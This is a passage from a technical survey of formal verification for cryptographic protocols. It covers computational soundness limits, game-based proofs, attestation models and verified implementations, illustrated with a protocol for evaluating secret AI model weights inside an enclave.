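The long proof of this result was done by hand. *Formalization of security* (2026) lists a formalization of the model in the proof assistant Isabelle, along with security proofs based on it for classic protocols, including the repaired Needham–Schroeder protocol.

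Each earlier theorem covered particular primitives in a particular modeling language. *CoSP* (Backes, Hofheinz and Unruh, 2009) separated the proofs for primitives from the proofs for languages, so five primitives and three languages need eight proofs instead of fifteen. It covered public-key encryption and signatures in the applied pi-calculus, the family of languages to which ProVerif's input language belongs. *Computational Soundness Results for Stateful Applied π Calculus* (2016) extended this to two languages for protocols that keep state, including SAPIC, a front end for Tamarin.

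### Hashes, XOR and Diffie–Hellman

The strong, pluggable kind of soundness does not extend to every primitive. *Limits of the BRSIM/UC Soundness of Dolev-Yao Models with Hashes* (Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner, 2008) proves that this soundness is impossible for ordinary symbolic models of hash functions. In one counterexample, an honest user picks a long random message $x$, sends $H(x)$ through the library, and gives $x$ to the attacker by another route. With the real library, the attacker hashes $x$ and sees that the values match. To reproduce this attack with the ideal library, a simulator has to show the attacker a bit string for $H(x)$. The simulator has no access to $x$ or the other route, so its string will almost certainly fail the attacker's check.

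The problem disappears if everyone has to query a central "random oracle" for hash values, because the simulator can then see each query and choose a consistent answer. Cryptographers often use this idealization, but SHA-256 is a public algorithm that anyone can run on their own. Without the idealization, the paper that proved the impossibility result could prove soundness in only a few cases, one of which is a protocol that hashes only single nonces. *New look at impossibility result on Dolev-Yao models with hashes* (Vajda, 2011) proposes a randomized hash primitive to get around the impossibility result.

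The impossibility result leaves room for weaker kinds of soundness, and it is not an attack on hash functions. *Computational Soundness of Indistinguishability Properties without Computable Parsing* (Comon-Lundh, Hagiya and colleagues) proves that every computational attack has a symbolic counterpart in a model with public-key encryption and a hash function. This is enough to transfer a given symbolic proof to the computational model, but it does not provide a library that works inside any protocol.

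With XOR, a symbolic proof may not imply a computational one even for secrecy alone. If an honest party sends the XOR of two long English texts, the attacker in the usual symbolic model learns neither, but a real codebreaker can recover both, as in the Wi-Fi attack with repeated keystreams. Backes and Pfitzmann (2009), in *Limits of the BRSIM/UC Soundness of Dolev-Yao-style XOR*, conclude that a sound model has to let the attacker split an XOR into its parts unless one part is uniformly random. They also show that the pluggable kind of soundness fails against active attackers, because a simulator that receives an XOR from the attacker cannot determine which terms went into it. They prove soundness only for attackers who just listen.

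They expected similar problems with the exponentiation in Diffie–Hellman, but thought that restricting its use might help. In the translation above, when the attacker sends a group element $u$, the translator has to write it as a term such as $g^z$. Finding $z$ means computing a discrete logarithm, which is supposed to be infeasible. Treating $u$ as a fresh value with no structure doesn't work either, because the attacker may have computed it as $g^x\cdot g^y$ from the honest parties' messages, and the standard equation has no term for this product.

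### The example protocol against the conditions

The table compares the example protocol, and a typical attested TLS 1.3 connection, with the usual conditions for soundness against active attackers.

| Condition | Example protocol | Attested TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption withstands chosen-ciphertext attacks | Holds with a suitable scheme | Holds with a suitable scheme |
| Every message has an unambiguous type | Holds if the labels cover all messages | Partly holds |
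| Honest parties generate their own decryption keys | Holds | Depends on who creates the keys |
| Nobody sends a secret key | Holds if step 3 counts as one operation | Fails if the channel delivers a decryption key |
| Parties are corrupt from the start or never | Holds for plain secrecy only | Fails for the stolen-key goals |
| No hashes of arbitrary data | Fails | Fails |
| No separate Diffie–Hellman messages | Holds | Fails |

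Cortier and Warinschi require encryption that stays secure even if the attacker can have other ciphertexts decrypted. *Computational Soundness of Passively Secure Encryption in Presence of Active Adversaries* (Meiser, 2010) shows that a weaker scheme is enough if honest parties never decrypt anything from the attacker. The enclave does not meet that condition because it decrypts uploads from anyone.

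If the model treats the two-part construction in step 3 as one encryption operation, the condition applies to the operation as a whole. If the model shows the fresh symmetric key as a separate term, D sends a secret key to the enclave, which the library of Backes and colleagues does not allow. Many attested TLS connections have the same problem at a higher level, because they exist to deliver a decryption key once the enclave has passed its checks.

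**Types.** The labels "key" and "result" distinguish the two kinds of report. But the report's data field on AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX holds only 64 bytes. A two-byte label, a 32-byte public key and two 15-byte nonces would fill it exactly. An ML-KEM public key is at least 800 bytes long, so the enclave has to put a hash of the key in the field, which makes the report in step 2 depend on a hash as well.

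The condition that signatures carry their verification key rules out key substitution, the attack that broke the early ACME draft. Such conditions matter even when the signature scheme meets the standard definition of security. Backes and colleagues wrote in their paper on the library that nobody had yet broken a previously proved protocol that used standard, provably secure cryptography. The key-substitution attacks published in 2019 succeeded against formally verified protocols, using signatures that met the standard definition.

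**Honest keys.** *Extracting and Verifying Cryptographic Models from C Protocol Code by Symbolic Execution* (2011) describes one class of protocols for which soundness holds. In these protocols, the parties use fresh randomness whenever they encrypt or generate a key, decrypt only with honestly generated keys, and never send those keys. The key delivery in the example meets these conditions because the enclave creates $s$ itself and keeps it.

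Earlier soundness theorems do not cover the log with two models for one ciphertext, because D chose both keys himself and the usual definitions of secure encryption protect only keys that an honest party generated. *Computational Soundness without Protocol Restrictions* (Backes, Malik and Unruh, 2012) lists dishonest keys and key cycles among the things those theorems excluded. Its own theorem allows dishonestly generated keys and works with existing symbolic tools, but requires a more demanding definition of secure encryption.

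**Corruption.** In the model of Cortier and Warinschi, the attacker chooses which parties to corrupt at the start and receives all of their keys and nonces. This is enough for the kind of plain secrecy proved earlier, but not for the more informative property that W stays secret unless an attestation key leaks, because that property lets the key leak at any time. The model also doesn't cover the relay attack, in which the attacker has the enclave's signing key but not its other secrets.

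The final report contains $h(W)$ and $h(T)$, which are hashes of arbitrary data, the case behind the impossibility result. The secrecy theorem also does not cover W, because W is not a nonce. W cannot satisfy the computational definition of secrecy at all, because an attacker can check candidates for W against the published $h(W)$, just as he can check candidate benchmarks against $h(T)$. D can hope at most that the attacker cannot reconstruct all of W, which would still allow him to learn half of it.

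The symbolic model has no equation for $\mathsf{eval}$, so in it different AI models always produce different results. In reality, two AI models can both score 71 percent. None of the theorems above covers such a function, so a soundness proof for the full protocol would need to treat the evaluation separately.

The scheme in step 3 may use Diffie–Hellman internally, because the condition concerns the security of the whole scheme. TLS, however, exchanges $g^x$ and $g^y$ as separate messages and hashes $g^{xy}$ to derive its keys, so the proof has to deal with both the exchange and the hashing directly. Replacing Diffie–Hellman with ML-KEM would leave the hashing in place.

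A ProVerif proof of the strongest binding goal, G3, would therefore apply only to the symbolic model until somebody supplied a computational proof. The lack of a computational proof doesn't make attested TLS insecure. The attacks on attested TLS, however, don't depend on any soundness theorem, because an attacker can carry out each step with real cryptography.

### Negligible at what key size?

Even a protocol that meets every condition gets only an asymptotic guarantee. The attacker's chance of success becomes negligible as $\eta$ grows, but the theorem does not bound that chance for the keys in use. For instance, the bound $\eta^{20}\cdot 2^{-\eta}$ is negligible, but at $\eta=128$ it equals $2^{140}\cdot 2^{-128}=2^{12}$, which gives no guarantee because a probability is never more than 1.

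This bound is invented, but real theorems have similar losses. In the theorem of Abadi and Rogaway, the advantage against the expressions can be $m+n$ times the advantage against the encryption scheme, where $m+n$ is the total number of hidden keys in the expressions. If there are $2^{20}$ hidden keys and the advantage against the scheme is at most $2^{-100}$, the bound is $2^{-80}$, which is still comfortable. The bound is worse for active attackers, because the reduction has to simulate every session and guess where the attack will happen. *A Symbolic Logic with Concrete Bounds for Cryptographic Protocols* (2015) describes soundness theorems as very strong general results that rest on complicated reductions and yield only asymptotic security.

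### Listing what the attacker cannot do

In 2012, Bana and Comon-Lundh proposed a symbolic method that avoids most of these conditions. It lists what the attacker cannot do and allows everything else, whereas the usual model allows only the actions it lists.

If $\varphi$ is the list of messages the attacker has seen, his next message is $\mathsf{att}(\varphi)$, where $\mathsf{att}$ stands for any efficient computation. No rule says how it works. The designer adds axioms, each of which follows from a standard cryptographic assumption. If the parties use the key $a$ only to sign, the axiom for unforgeable signatures is roughly

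$$\mathsf{check}(\mathsf{att}(\varphi),\mathsf{pk}(a))=x\ \Rightarrow\ x=y_1\vee\dots\vee x=y_n$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the messages in $\varphi$ that the holder of $a$ has signed. In words, a valid signature from the attacker must be on a message that the honest signer signed. A proof shows that a violation of the property would contradict the axioms.

In the example protocol, the axiom implies that the hardware signed the data in any report D accepts. D has checked the label and the measurement, so the data must come from an enclave with measurement m, and the key in it is that enclave's key. In the flawed design, the report does not include the key, so the axiom does not constrain the key D received and the proof cannot continue.

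The argument also requires that no "result" report has the same bit string as a "key" report. In the usual symbolic model, distinct terms are unequal by definition. Here the designer has to state this requirement as an axiom, so it appears in the list of properties the implementation must ensure.

Diffie–Hellman can be handled the same way, with the usual assumption that $(g^x,g^y,g^{xy})$ is indistinguishable from $(g^x,g^y,g^z)$ for random $x$, $y$ and $z$ as the axiom. The attacker may multiply group elements or send strange ones, because no axiom forbids it. Forgetting one of the attacker's abilities therefore does no harm. A forgotten axiom may keep the designer from proving that a secure protocol is secure, but it will not let him prove that an insecure one is.

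Squirrel, presented by Baelde, Delaune and colleagues in 2021, is a prover based on this approach. The user directs the proof and the tool checks each step. This takes more work than using ProVerif, which searches for proofs automatically, and Squirrel does not produce an attack when a proof fails. In the original version, the guarantee held for any fixed number of sessions but not for a number that grows with $\eta$. Baelde and colleagues extended the logic in 2024 to give explicit bounds on the attacker's success probability, which addresses both this limit and the problem of asymptotic guarantees. The proposals for attested channels discussed earlier used ProVerif or Tamarin instead.

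## What do CryptoVerif and EasyCrypt proofs add?

A designer can also prove a protocol secure directly in the computational model. Cryptographers have long written such proofs on paper. CryptoVerif searches for them automatically, and EasyCrypt checks proofs that people write. Proofs in both tools bound the attacker's chance of success for a given key size and number of sessions, whereas soundness theorems show only that this chance becomes negligible for large enough keys.

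### A proof as a sequence of games

A game is a program in which the attacker, an arbitrary efficient algorithm, interacts with the honest parties and finally outputs a bit. The proof starts from a game that describes the real protocol and ends with one in which the attacker obviously cannot succeed. In between, the author changes one thing at a time and bounds the effect of each change. If $p_i$ is the probability that the attacker outputs 1 in Game $i$, then

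$$|p_0-p_5|\ \le\ |p_0-p_1|+|p_1-p_2|+\dots+|p_4-p_5|$$

Some changes stop the game when an unlikely event happens. The two games run identically until then, so the attacker's chances of winning them differ by at most the probability of the event. Other changes replace a value with one that should look the same to the attacker, such as replacing a derived key with a random one. If the attacker's output changed noticeably, anyone could break the primitive by running this attacker as a subroutine.

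### The sequence for the secrecy of W

The attacker can always test guesses at W against the published $h(W)$, so a realistic goal for the example protocol is that he learns nothing about W except its length, its hash, and the results of evaluations that use W.

Schnabl and colleagues argue in prose that the weights stay secret, but they name the assumptions that a proof needs: a collision-resistant hash function, key encapsulation and authenticated encryption that both withstand chosen-ciphertext attacks, and an unforgeable attestation signature.

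Suppose there are at most $q$ enclave runs, and D and E each make at most $q$ requests. Nonces have $n$ bits. D relies on $N$ signature keys, which are the attestation keys of all genuine chips plus the vendor's own. Because the report's data field is small, the enclave fills it with a hash of $(\text{key},pk,n_D,n_E)$. Each $\varepsilon$ below is the attacker's best chance against one instance of a primitive.

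- Game 0 is the real protocol.
- Game 1 stops if two honest nonces are equal. There are fewer than $2q^2$ pairs, so this costs at most $2q^2/2^n$.
- Game 2 stops if two different inputs have the same hash, which costs $\varepsilon_{hash}$. From here on, m identifies the agreed code, and the data field identifies one public key and one pair of nonces.
- Game 3 stops if D accepts a report that the hardware never signed. The attacker may forge under any of the $N$ keys, so this costs $N\varepsilon_{sig}$. D now encrypts only to keys that belong to enclaves running the agreed code.
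- Game 4 replaces the symmetric key that D encapsulates with a random one, which the enclave also uses when D's ciphertext arrives. The proof does this for one enclave at a time, at a total cost of $q\varepsilon_{kem}$.
- Game 5 encrypts zeros in place of W. If D's ciphertext arrives unchanged, the enclave looks up W in a private table, and it rejects altered versions. This costs $q\varepsilon_{ae}$.

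In Game 5 the weights no longer cross the network, so the attacker gets only what the goal allows. The total is

$$|p_0-p_5|\ \le\ \frac{2q^2}{2^n}+\varepsilon_{hash}+N\varepsilon_{sig}+q\,\varepsilon_{kem}+q\,\varepsilon_{ae}$$

The symbolic secrecy argument did not need the nonces, but in the game-based proof they ensure that D never encrypts to the same enclave key twice, which keeps the count in Games 4 and 5 simple. The flawed design's report leaves out the key, so nothing justifies Game 4 there.

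### What the number means

Take a million sessions and a million chips, so $q=N=2^{20}$, with 256-bit nonces and $2^{-128}$ for each $\varepsilon$. Then

$$2^{-215}+2^{-128}+3\cdot2^{-108}\ <\ 2^{-106}$$

An attacker's chance of success is less than 2^-105. The protocol is about 22 bits weaker than its primitives because the attacker can target many sessions and keys.

The bound also shows which design choices matter. Putting a hash in the data field leaves room for 32-byte nonces. If the designer had instead packed a short key and two 15-byte nonces into the field's 64 bytes, the first term would be $2^{41}/2^{120}=2^{-79}$, by far the largest in the bound.

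However, $2^{-128}$ is optimistic because each $\varepsilon$ grows with the attacker's effort. An attacker who tries $2^{80}$ keys against a 128-bit cipher succeeds with probability $2^{-48}$, and a million uploads raise the bound to $2^{-28}$, or about one in 270 million. With 256-bit keys, this part of the bound shrinks to $2^{-156}$.

A longer key does not offset the security lost by encrypting a larger file. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues uses AES-GCM, which makes its keystream from 128-bit blocks that never repeat under one key. Truly random blocks would occasionally repeat, so an attacker can distinguish a long keystream from random data with a slight advantage, about $b^2/2^{129}$ for $b$ blocks. A terabyte of weights has $2^{36}$ blocks, which gives an advantage of $2^{-57}$ per upload and $2^{-37}$ for a million uploads. D has to split such a file anyway, since GCM handles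 at most about 64 gigabytes per message. Using a fresh key for every gigabyte would reduce the advantage to $2^{-67}$ per upload.

An attacker who notices that blocks don't repeat learns very little about W, so this leak is not alarming. But a symbolic proof gives the same "true" for a kilobyte as for a terabyte. The formula also depends on values of $\varepsilon$ that nobody has proved. They are based on years of failed attempts to break the primitives. As in the symbolic model, one leaked attestation key makes the guarantee useless, because $\varepsilon_{sig}$ is then 1 for that key.

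### Three tools

With CryptoVerif, the user writes the first game and states an assumption for each primitive. The tool then produces the sequence of games, either automatically or with hints from the user (Blanchet, 2023, *CryptoVerif*). It also computes the bound from the number of sessions and the probability of breaking each primitive. *Computational Security Analysis of the UMTS and LTE Authentication and Key Agreement* (2012), which applies the tool to mobile phone networks, explains that CryptoVerif ends a proof by checking from the form of the last game whether the property obviously holds. If the search fails, the property may still be true, and the user sometimes has to finish the proof by inspecting the last game.

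In EasyCrypt, people write the games and the arguments between them. The tool checks these in a probabilistic relational logic, which means a logic for comparing two programs that make random choices. Consider these two:

$$c_1:\ r\leftarrow\{0,1\}^n;\ \mathsf{return}\ r\oplus x$$
$$c_2:\ r\leftarrow\{0,1\}^n;\ \mathsf{return}\ r$$

We can show that the outputs of $c_1$ and $c_2$ have the same distribution by pairing each run of $c_1$ that draws $r$ with the run of $c_2$ that draws $r\oplus x$. Paired runs are equally likely and return the same string, so an attacker learns nothing about $x$ from the output of $c_1$. An EasyCrypt proof consists of many such pairings, and automatic solvers handle the routine steps.

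SSProve works inside Rocq, a general proof assistant formerly called Coq. It divides a game into packages, which are sets of procedures with a common memory. Suppose $P$ is the protocol, and $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ are a real and an ideal signature package that $P$ calls. Then

$$\mathsf{Adv}(A;\ P\circ Q_0,\ P\circ Q_1)=\mathsf{Adv}(A\circ P;\ Q_0,\ Q_1)$$

where $\mathsf{Adv}$ measures how well the attacker $A$ can tell two games apart. The protocol becomes part of the attacker, and only the signature remains to analyze. A proof about one package can therefore serve in many protocols.

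| | CryptoVerif | EasyCrypt | SSProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the games | The tool, often with hints | The user | The user |
| Effort | A model and some guidance | Often months of expert work | A few thousand lines for a small protocol |
| Typical scale | Whole protocols | Primitives, and a few large protocols | Textbook schemes and small protocols |
| What the reader has to trust | The tool and the assumptions given to it | The tool and its solvers | Rocq's core and SSProve's definitions |

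Zain, Mähn and colleagues (2025) say in *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve* that EasyCrypt has remained hard to apply even after a decade. People can use EasyCrypt together with CryptoVerif through CV2EC, a translator published in 2024. It exports CryptoVerif's assumptions to EasyCrypt, where users can derive them from more basic ones.

### Published proofs and their models

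Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi used CryptoVerif on draft 18 of TLS 1.3 in 2017. They proved security separately for the initial handshake, the handshake from stored keys and the encryption of data, then combined the results by hand. They used a ProVerif model instead to study attacks that mix TLS 1.3 with older versions.

In 2019, Lipp, Blanchet and Bhargavan proved the security of WireGuard, a virtual private network protocol, including its data messages. Their model of Curve25519 allows for software that does not check incoming points, so it covers the small-order points that many symbolic models leave out. *Computationally Bounded Robust Compilation and Universally Composable Security* (2024) uses CryptoVerif to show that WireGuard is universally composable, meaning it stays secure whatever else runs alongside it. The proof models an ideal version of the protocol as one game and the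 real protocol as another, then shows that no efficient attacker can tell them apart.

HPKE, an internet standard for public-key encryption, has the same two-part structure as step 3 of the example. In 2021, Alwen, Blanchet and colleagues analyzed its authenticated mode, in which the sender also uses a key of its own. This mode would stop strangers from uploading to the enclave if the enclave knows the public keys of D and E in advance. However, an attacker who has stolen the recipient's private key could still pose as a legitimate sender.

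In 2019, Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues used EasyCrypt to prove the security of the protocol that manages the top-level keys in Amazon's key management service. The proof was the largest EasyCrypt development at the time. In 2024, Almeida and colleagues proved that ML-KEM withstands chosen-ciphertext attacks if a certain lattice problem is hard and its hash functions behave like random oracles. For the example protocol, this result would replace the bare assumption about $\varepsilon_{kem}$ with one about the lattice problem. The proof covers only the primitive, so it does not settle the dispute over TLS with ML-KEM alone.

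### An attestation proof with advantage zero

Zain and colleagues describe their work as the first machine-checked proof that remote attestation is secure against forgery. In their model, a verifier sends a random challenge, and the device signs a hash of the challenge and its own state. A newcomer to SSProve wrote the 2,356-line proof. Its main theorem is that every attacker has an advantage of exactly 0 in distinguishing the real protocol from an ideal one that accepts only the signatures it has recorded.

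The bound of zero means this theorem can't be about forgery by arbitrary attackers, because an attacker who guesses a signature at random has a tiny chance of being right. The attacker in this game supplies a message but never a signature. The game signs the message and immediately verifies its own signature. The proof that the two versions are equal therefore only requires verification to accept genuine signatures, so a scheme that accepted every string as a valid signature would also satisfy the theorem.

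The researchers tried the game in which the attacker submits signatures himself. SSProve compares two packages procedure by procedure, so it required a proof that verification accepts exactly the recorded signatures for every possible input. They could not prove this, and they leave open whether the textbook definitions or the tools should change. They argue informally that their protocol game captures the same notion as unforgeability, but the example of the scheme that accepts everything counts against this.

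Their reductions from attestation to signatures are more useful, because they could be combined with a better signature proof. One of these reductions, like the symbolic model, assumes that no two inputs have the same hash. This cannot be true of SHA-256, which has more possible inputs than outputs. Game 2 in the sequence above needs only the realistic assumption that nobody can find a collision.

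### Computational work on attested channels

The sequence for the example protocol would carry over fairly directly to HTTPA, which adds an attested channel on top of ordinary web encryption. Gu and colleagues note that in HTTPA, an attested key for unwrapping other keys controls who can read the data. This key is much like $s$ in the example. Attested TLS needs extra steps for its Diffie–Hellman exchange and its hashing.

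*LURK-T* (2025) analyzes a related design in the computational model. The design splits a TLS 1.3 server into two parts and runs the part that performs the sensitive cryptographic operations in an enclave. The paper proves authentication and channel security, and defines a property called trusted key-binding. This property requires that the enclave can compute the channel's keys and that someone can check, possibly later, an attestation of the handshake that produced them.

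Trusted key-binding resembles the binding goal G3, since both concern the keys that protect the data. But the part of the server outside the enclave also uses these keys, so trusted key-binding would not protect W from the host operator, who could read the traffic in the part of the server they control. D needs a property that ensures only the enclave has the keys.

### Attestation as a game

Ordinary definitions of secure key exchange assume that each party has a long-term key, but D's partner is one running copy of a program. *Foundations of Hardware-Based Attested Computation and Application to SGX* (Barbosa, Portela and colleagues, 2016) addresses this by defining attested computation. It uses this definition to build a key exchange for attestation, and then a scheme for outsourcing computation to someone else's machine. *Secure Multiparty Computation from SGX* (Portela, Barbosa and colleagues,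 2017) extends the definition to several users who share an enclave.

The model has an ideal machine with commands to load a program into an enclave and to run it on an input. Each input carries a label that shows which user it belongs to. The attacker controls everything outside the enclaves and can start as many copies as he likes. A user sends inputs, checks the attested outputs, and records the exchange as a trace $T$. For each copy of the program, let $T'$ be the trace of this user's inputs together with the correct outputs. The attacker wins if the user accepts every output, but no copy satisfies

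$$T\sqsubseteq T'$$

which means that $T$ is an initial part of $T'$. The definition cannot demand equality, because the attacker can always withhold the remaining messages.

Numbering the messages is not enough to meet this definition, because the attacker can run several copies of the enclave and mix their outputs, each with the right number. In the scheme of Portela and colleagues, every attested output therefore includes the user's entire exchange with the enclave so far. The example protocol does not meet the definition, because its final report does not identify the enclave that sent the first report. If the attacker runs two copies, D can receive a key report from one and a result from the other. Adding $pk$ to the final report would link the two reports.

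Portela and colleagues then prove a protocol for joint computation on private inputs. The proof first replaces the users' session keys with random ones, then replaces the encrypted data with dummy messages of the same length, and finally excludes forged messages. These three steps closely match Games 4 and 5. The program in the enclave also contains the participants' public key material, so its measurement fixes who may take part. This prevents strangers from uploading, which they can do in the example enclave.

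### Attestation as an ideal functionality

Pass, Shi and Tramèr, in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, published in 2017, describe all the attested processors in the world as one imaginary trusted party, $\mathcal{G}_{att}$. It has a single signature key pair and two main commands, which only owners of a processor may use:

- $\mathsf{install}(prog)$ creates an enclave with the program $prog$ and returns a fresh identifier $eid$.
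- $\mathsf{resume}(eid,x)$ runs the program on input $x$ and its stored memory. It returns the output $y$ with a signature over $(eid,prog,y)$ and the number of the session.

Nobody can see or change the memory. All chips sign with the same key in this model, so a report shows that some genuine processor ran the program, but not which one.

They aimed for universal composability and proved that two parties can achieve it for any joint computation if both have such a processor. If only one does, this is impossible in general without further trusted setup.

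This is because the proof has to construct a simulator, which plays the role of the honest party and recovers the dishonest party's input from that party's messages. If the dishonest party has a processor, that party must give it the input, which the simulator can observe. If only the honest party has one, the simulator has no special access to $\mathcal{G}_{att}$, because everyone shares it. Any method the simulator used to recover the input would then also let the real recipient recover it, which would break secrecy.

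In the example protocol the cloud provider has the processor, and D and E have none, so the impossibility result applies. D and E therefore cannot assume that a proof of their protocol in isolation still holds when the same attestation keys are used in other protocols. The result does not mean that an attacker can get W. One visible effect is that a published report proves to outsiders that somebody with a genuine processor took part. This is an unwanted side effect in many protocols, but in an evaluation it is the reason for signing R.

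Pass and colleagues avoid the impossibility by adding a public reference string and an authority that can issue an identity key to each party. Honest parties never ask for theirs. The enclave program gives a party's channel key to anyone who presents that party's identity key, and the simulator uses this to recover inputs. D might well refuse to approve code with such a back door, even though the proof shows it is harmless as long as the identity keys stay secret. Portela and colleagues chose a simpler protocol and gave up composability.

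Pass and colleagues also show that one processor cannot guarantee fairness for every computation, even with a trusted clock. Fairness means that either both parties get the result or neither does. If D colludes with the cloud provider, D can read a bad score and then keep it from E. The signature on R proves what the result was but does not ensure that E receives it.

### The chip, the specification and the attacker

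A computational proof replaces perfect cryptography with stated assumptions, but it still treats the enclave as ideal. Pass and colleagues do not claim that any existing processor provably realizes their model, $\mathcal{G}_{att}$. In *AGATE* (2024), Martinico and Kohlweiss doubt that any real enclave does, given the attacks published since. They cite a protocol that is secure with $\mathcal{G}_{att}$ but loses confidentiality if the attacker can roll an enclave back to an earlier state. In their own model, the designer can list the attacks a given enclave permits, then prove either that the protocol stays secure despite them or that an extra layer of protection prevents them.

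*A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves* (Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues) defines an idealized enclave platform and gives machine-checked proofs that models of Intel's SGX and MIT's Sanctum processor implement it against certain attackers. This narrows the gap between the idealized platform and real hardware, although the proofs cover models of the processors rather than the chips themselves.

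The specification can also be wrong. For example, an attestation game might give the attacker no way to submit a forgery. The games for the example protocol assume, as the symbolic proof does, that R is safe to publish no matter who supplied the tests. If that assumption fails, W leaks even though the proven bound is still $2^{-106}$.

The attacker in these games sees only messages. He learns the length of a ciphertext, but not how long the enclave took to answer or which memory addresses it used. Portela and colleagues wrote their protocol code so that neither its running time nor its memory accesses depend on secrets. The program that users outsource, which in an evaluation is the code that runs the model, has to follow the same rule, but Portela and colleagues leave that to whoever writes it.

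## Does a verified implementation close the gap between model and code?

Symbolic and computational proofs both assume that the program in the enclave carries out the steps of the protocol and sends nothing else. A verified implementation replaces part of this assumption with a machine-checked proof about the code. The label "formally verified" can refer to any of several properties:

- Memory safety: the program never reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved.
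- Functional correctness: for every input, the program computes what a mathematical specification prescribes.
- Secret independence: within a model of what affects timing, the program's timing does not depend on secret values.
- Protocol security: the program keeps its secrets and reaches agreement with its partners, whatever an attacker does on the network.

Having one of these properties does not guarantee the others. A correct encryption routine will encrypt the weights W to the attacker's key if the surrounding program passes it that key.

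### Three ways to connect a proof to code

Developers can write a program in a language made for proofs and generate ordinary code from it. The developers of HACL*, the verified library that lacked a check for small-order points in 2019, write each algorithm in F*, a programming language with a built-in prover, and use a compiler called KaRaMeL to turn it into C. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) counts 245,000 lines of verified F*, which yield 135,000 lines of C and assembly for users such as Firefox and Linux. Users have to trust F*, KaRaMeL, the C compiler, and 1,800 lines of unverified C that adapt the library to different platforms.

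Bhargavan, Fournet and colleagues applied a similar idea to a whole protocol in 2013 with miTLS, an implementation of TLS in the language F#. They annotated the code so that a type checker could establish its security in the computational model. DY* is a symbolic counterpart in F*. A developer writes an executable protocol and then reasons about the corresponding model in the same language. Its proofs treat cryptography as perfect, as ProVerif's do.

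A second approach starts from ordinary code and extracts a model from it. The hax toolchain translates Rust programs into the input languages of several provers because, as Bhargavan, Buyse and colleagues argue in *hax*, different provers suit different goals. *Cryptographic protocol verification with hax* (Kiefer and Schneider-Bensch, 2024) uses the toolchain to extract a ProVerif model of the TLS 1.3 handshake from Bertie, a TLS library written in Rust. *Formal Security and Functional Verification of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations in Rust* (Bhargavan, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) applies three provers to Bertie: F* to show that it parses messages correctly and does not crash, ProVerif for server authentication and the secrecy of session keys, and SSProve for parts of a computational proof.

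Another approach keeps an existing program and an existing model, and proves that the program does only what the model allows. Arquint, Wolf and colleagues (2022) do this for Tamarin in *Sound Verification of Security Protocols*. Their tool turns each role in a Tamarin model into a specification of permitted inputs and outputs. Each send or receive needs and uses up a permission, which becomes usable only after the previous step. A code verifier then checks that the program never acts without permission.

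In the example protocol, the developer D would have permission to send $\mathsf{aenc}(W,x)$ only after receiving a valid report that contains the measurement m, D's nonce and the key $x$. If D's program skipped one of these checks, it would fail verification. An enclave program that writes W to an unencrypted log file would also fail, as long as the verifier treats writing to a file as output.

Suppose $c_D$, $c_E$ and $c_S$ are the programs of D, the evaluator E and the enclave, $\mathcal{A}$ is the attacker, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the Tamarin model. Arquint and colleagues prove, for any model that meets some mild syntactic conditions, that

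$$\mathrm{Tr}(c_D,c_E,c_S,\mathcal{A})\subseteq\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{R})$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the set of possible traces. If Tamarin has shown that a property holds in every trace of $\mathcal{R}$, the property also holds for the programs. This covers secrecy and agreement but not equivalence properties, such as hiding which of two known benchmarks E used. The proof also has to connect the model's terms to real byte strings, which is where programs that join fields carelessly go wrong.

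Arquint and colleagues tested the method on part of the official Go implementation of WireGuard's key exchange, and the verified part still works with ordinary WireGuard software. *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (2025) extends this kind of verification to large codebases by proving a small core in detail and automatically checking that the rest cannot interfere with its secrets.

| Project | Connection between proof and code | Properties | Trusted without proof |
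|---|---|---|---|
| HACL* | Generates C from F* | Memory safety, functional correctness, secret independence of the source | F*, two compilers, 1,800 lines of C |
| miTLS | Compiles verified F# | Computational protocol security | Type checker, F# compiler, strength of the primitives |
| DY* | Uses one F* program as model and code | Symbolic protocol security | F*, its compiler, perfect cryptography |
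| Bertie | Extracts models from Rust | Symbolic protocol security, correct parsing, no crashes | hax, the provers, the Rust compiler, the cryptographic library |
| WireGuard in Go | Proves that code follows a Tamarin model | Symbolic protocol security, memory safety | Tamarin, the code verifier, the Go compiler, perfect cryptography |

### Secret-independent code and the compiler

A proof of secret independence needs a leakage model, which lists what an observer can see while the program runs. The usual model counts every branch the program takes and every memory address it accesses. Stricter versions also count the operands of instructions whose running time varies, such as division. Let $L(x,s)$ be the list of observations when the program runs on public input $x$ and secret $s$. The program is secret-independent if

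$$L(x,s)=L(x,s')$$

for all $x$ and all secrets $s$ and $s'$ of the same length. The usual model ignores power consumption, and its simplest version also ignores instructions that the processor executes speculatively and then discards. Such omissions matter more in an enclave, where the attacker may operate the machine.

HACL* enforces the rule through types. Secret integers have their own type, and F* rejects any program that branches on such a value or uses it as an array index.

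The compiler can undo this work. Suppose a program has to pick $a$ if a secret bit is 1 and $b$ if it is 0. An ordinary "if" would reveal the bit through the branch, so the programmer creates a mask $m$, which is all ones or all zeros depending on the bit, and computes

$$r=b\oplus(m\wedge(a\oplus b))$$

This formula has no branch, but an optimizing compiler may detect that $r$ is always either $a$ or $b$ and produce a branch because it runs faster. In 2024, Antoon Purnal found that the Clang compiler did this to the reference code of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, and he recovered a secret key from the timing within minutes.

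A program can give the right answers even if the compiler has introduced a side channel, so a proof that the compiler preserves functional correctness, such as the one for the C compiler CompCert, does not rule out side channels. *The Last Mile* (2019) instead uses Jasmin, a language close enough to assembly that the compiler has little freedom. The paper's framework lets programmers prove that fast code is both correct and protected against side channels. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* claims both properties for the company's ML-KEM code. PQShield is preparing that code for Signal's contact discovery service, which Signal runs in enclaves.

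Bhargavan concedes that libcrux, a newer library he works on at the company Cryspen, has this problem too. Its developers follow careful coding practices but do not prove that the compiled program resists side channels.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities in two verified libraries

Cryspen's libcrux is a Rust library that combines code from HACL* with new algorithms that Cryspen verifies using hax. A related library, hpke-rs, implements HPKE, a public-key encryption standard that resembles step 3 of the example protocol. Users of Cryspen's code include the messaging app Signal.

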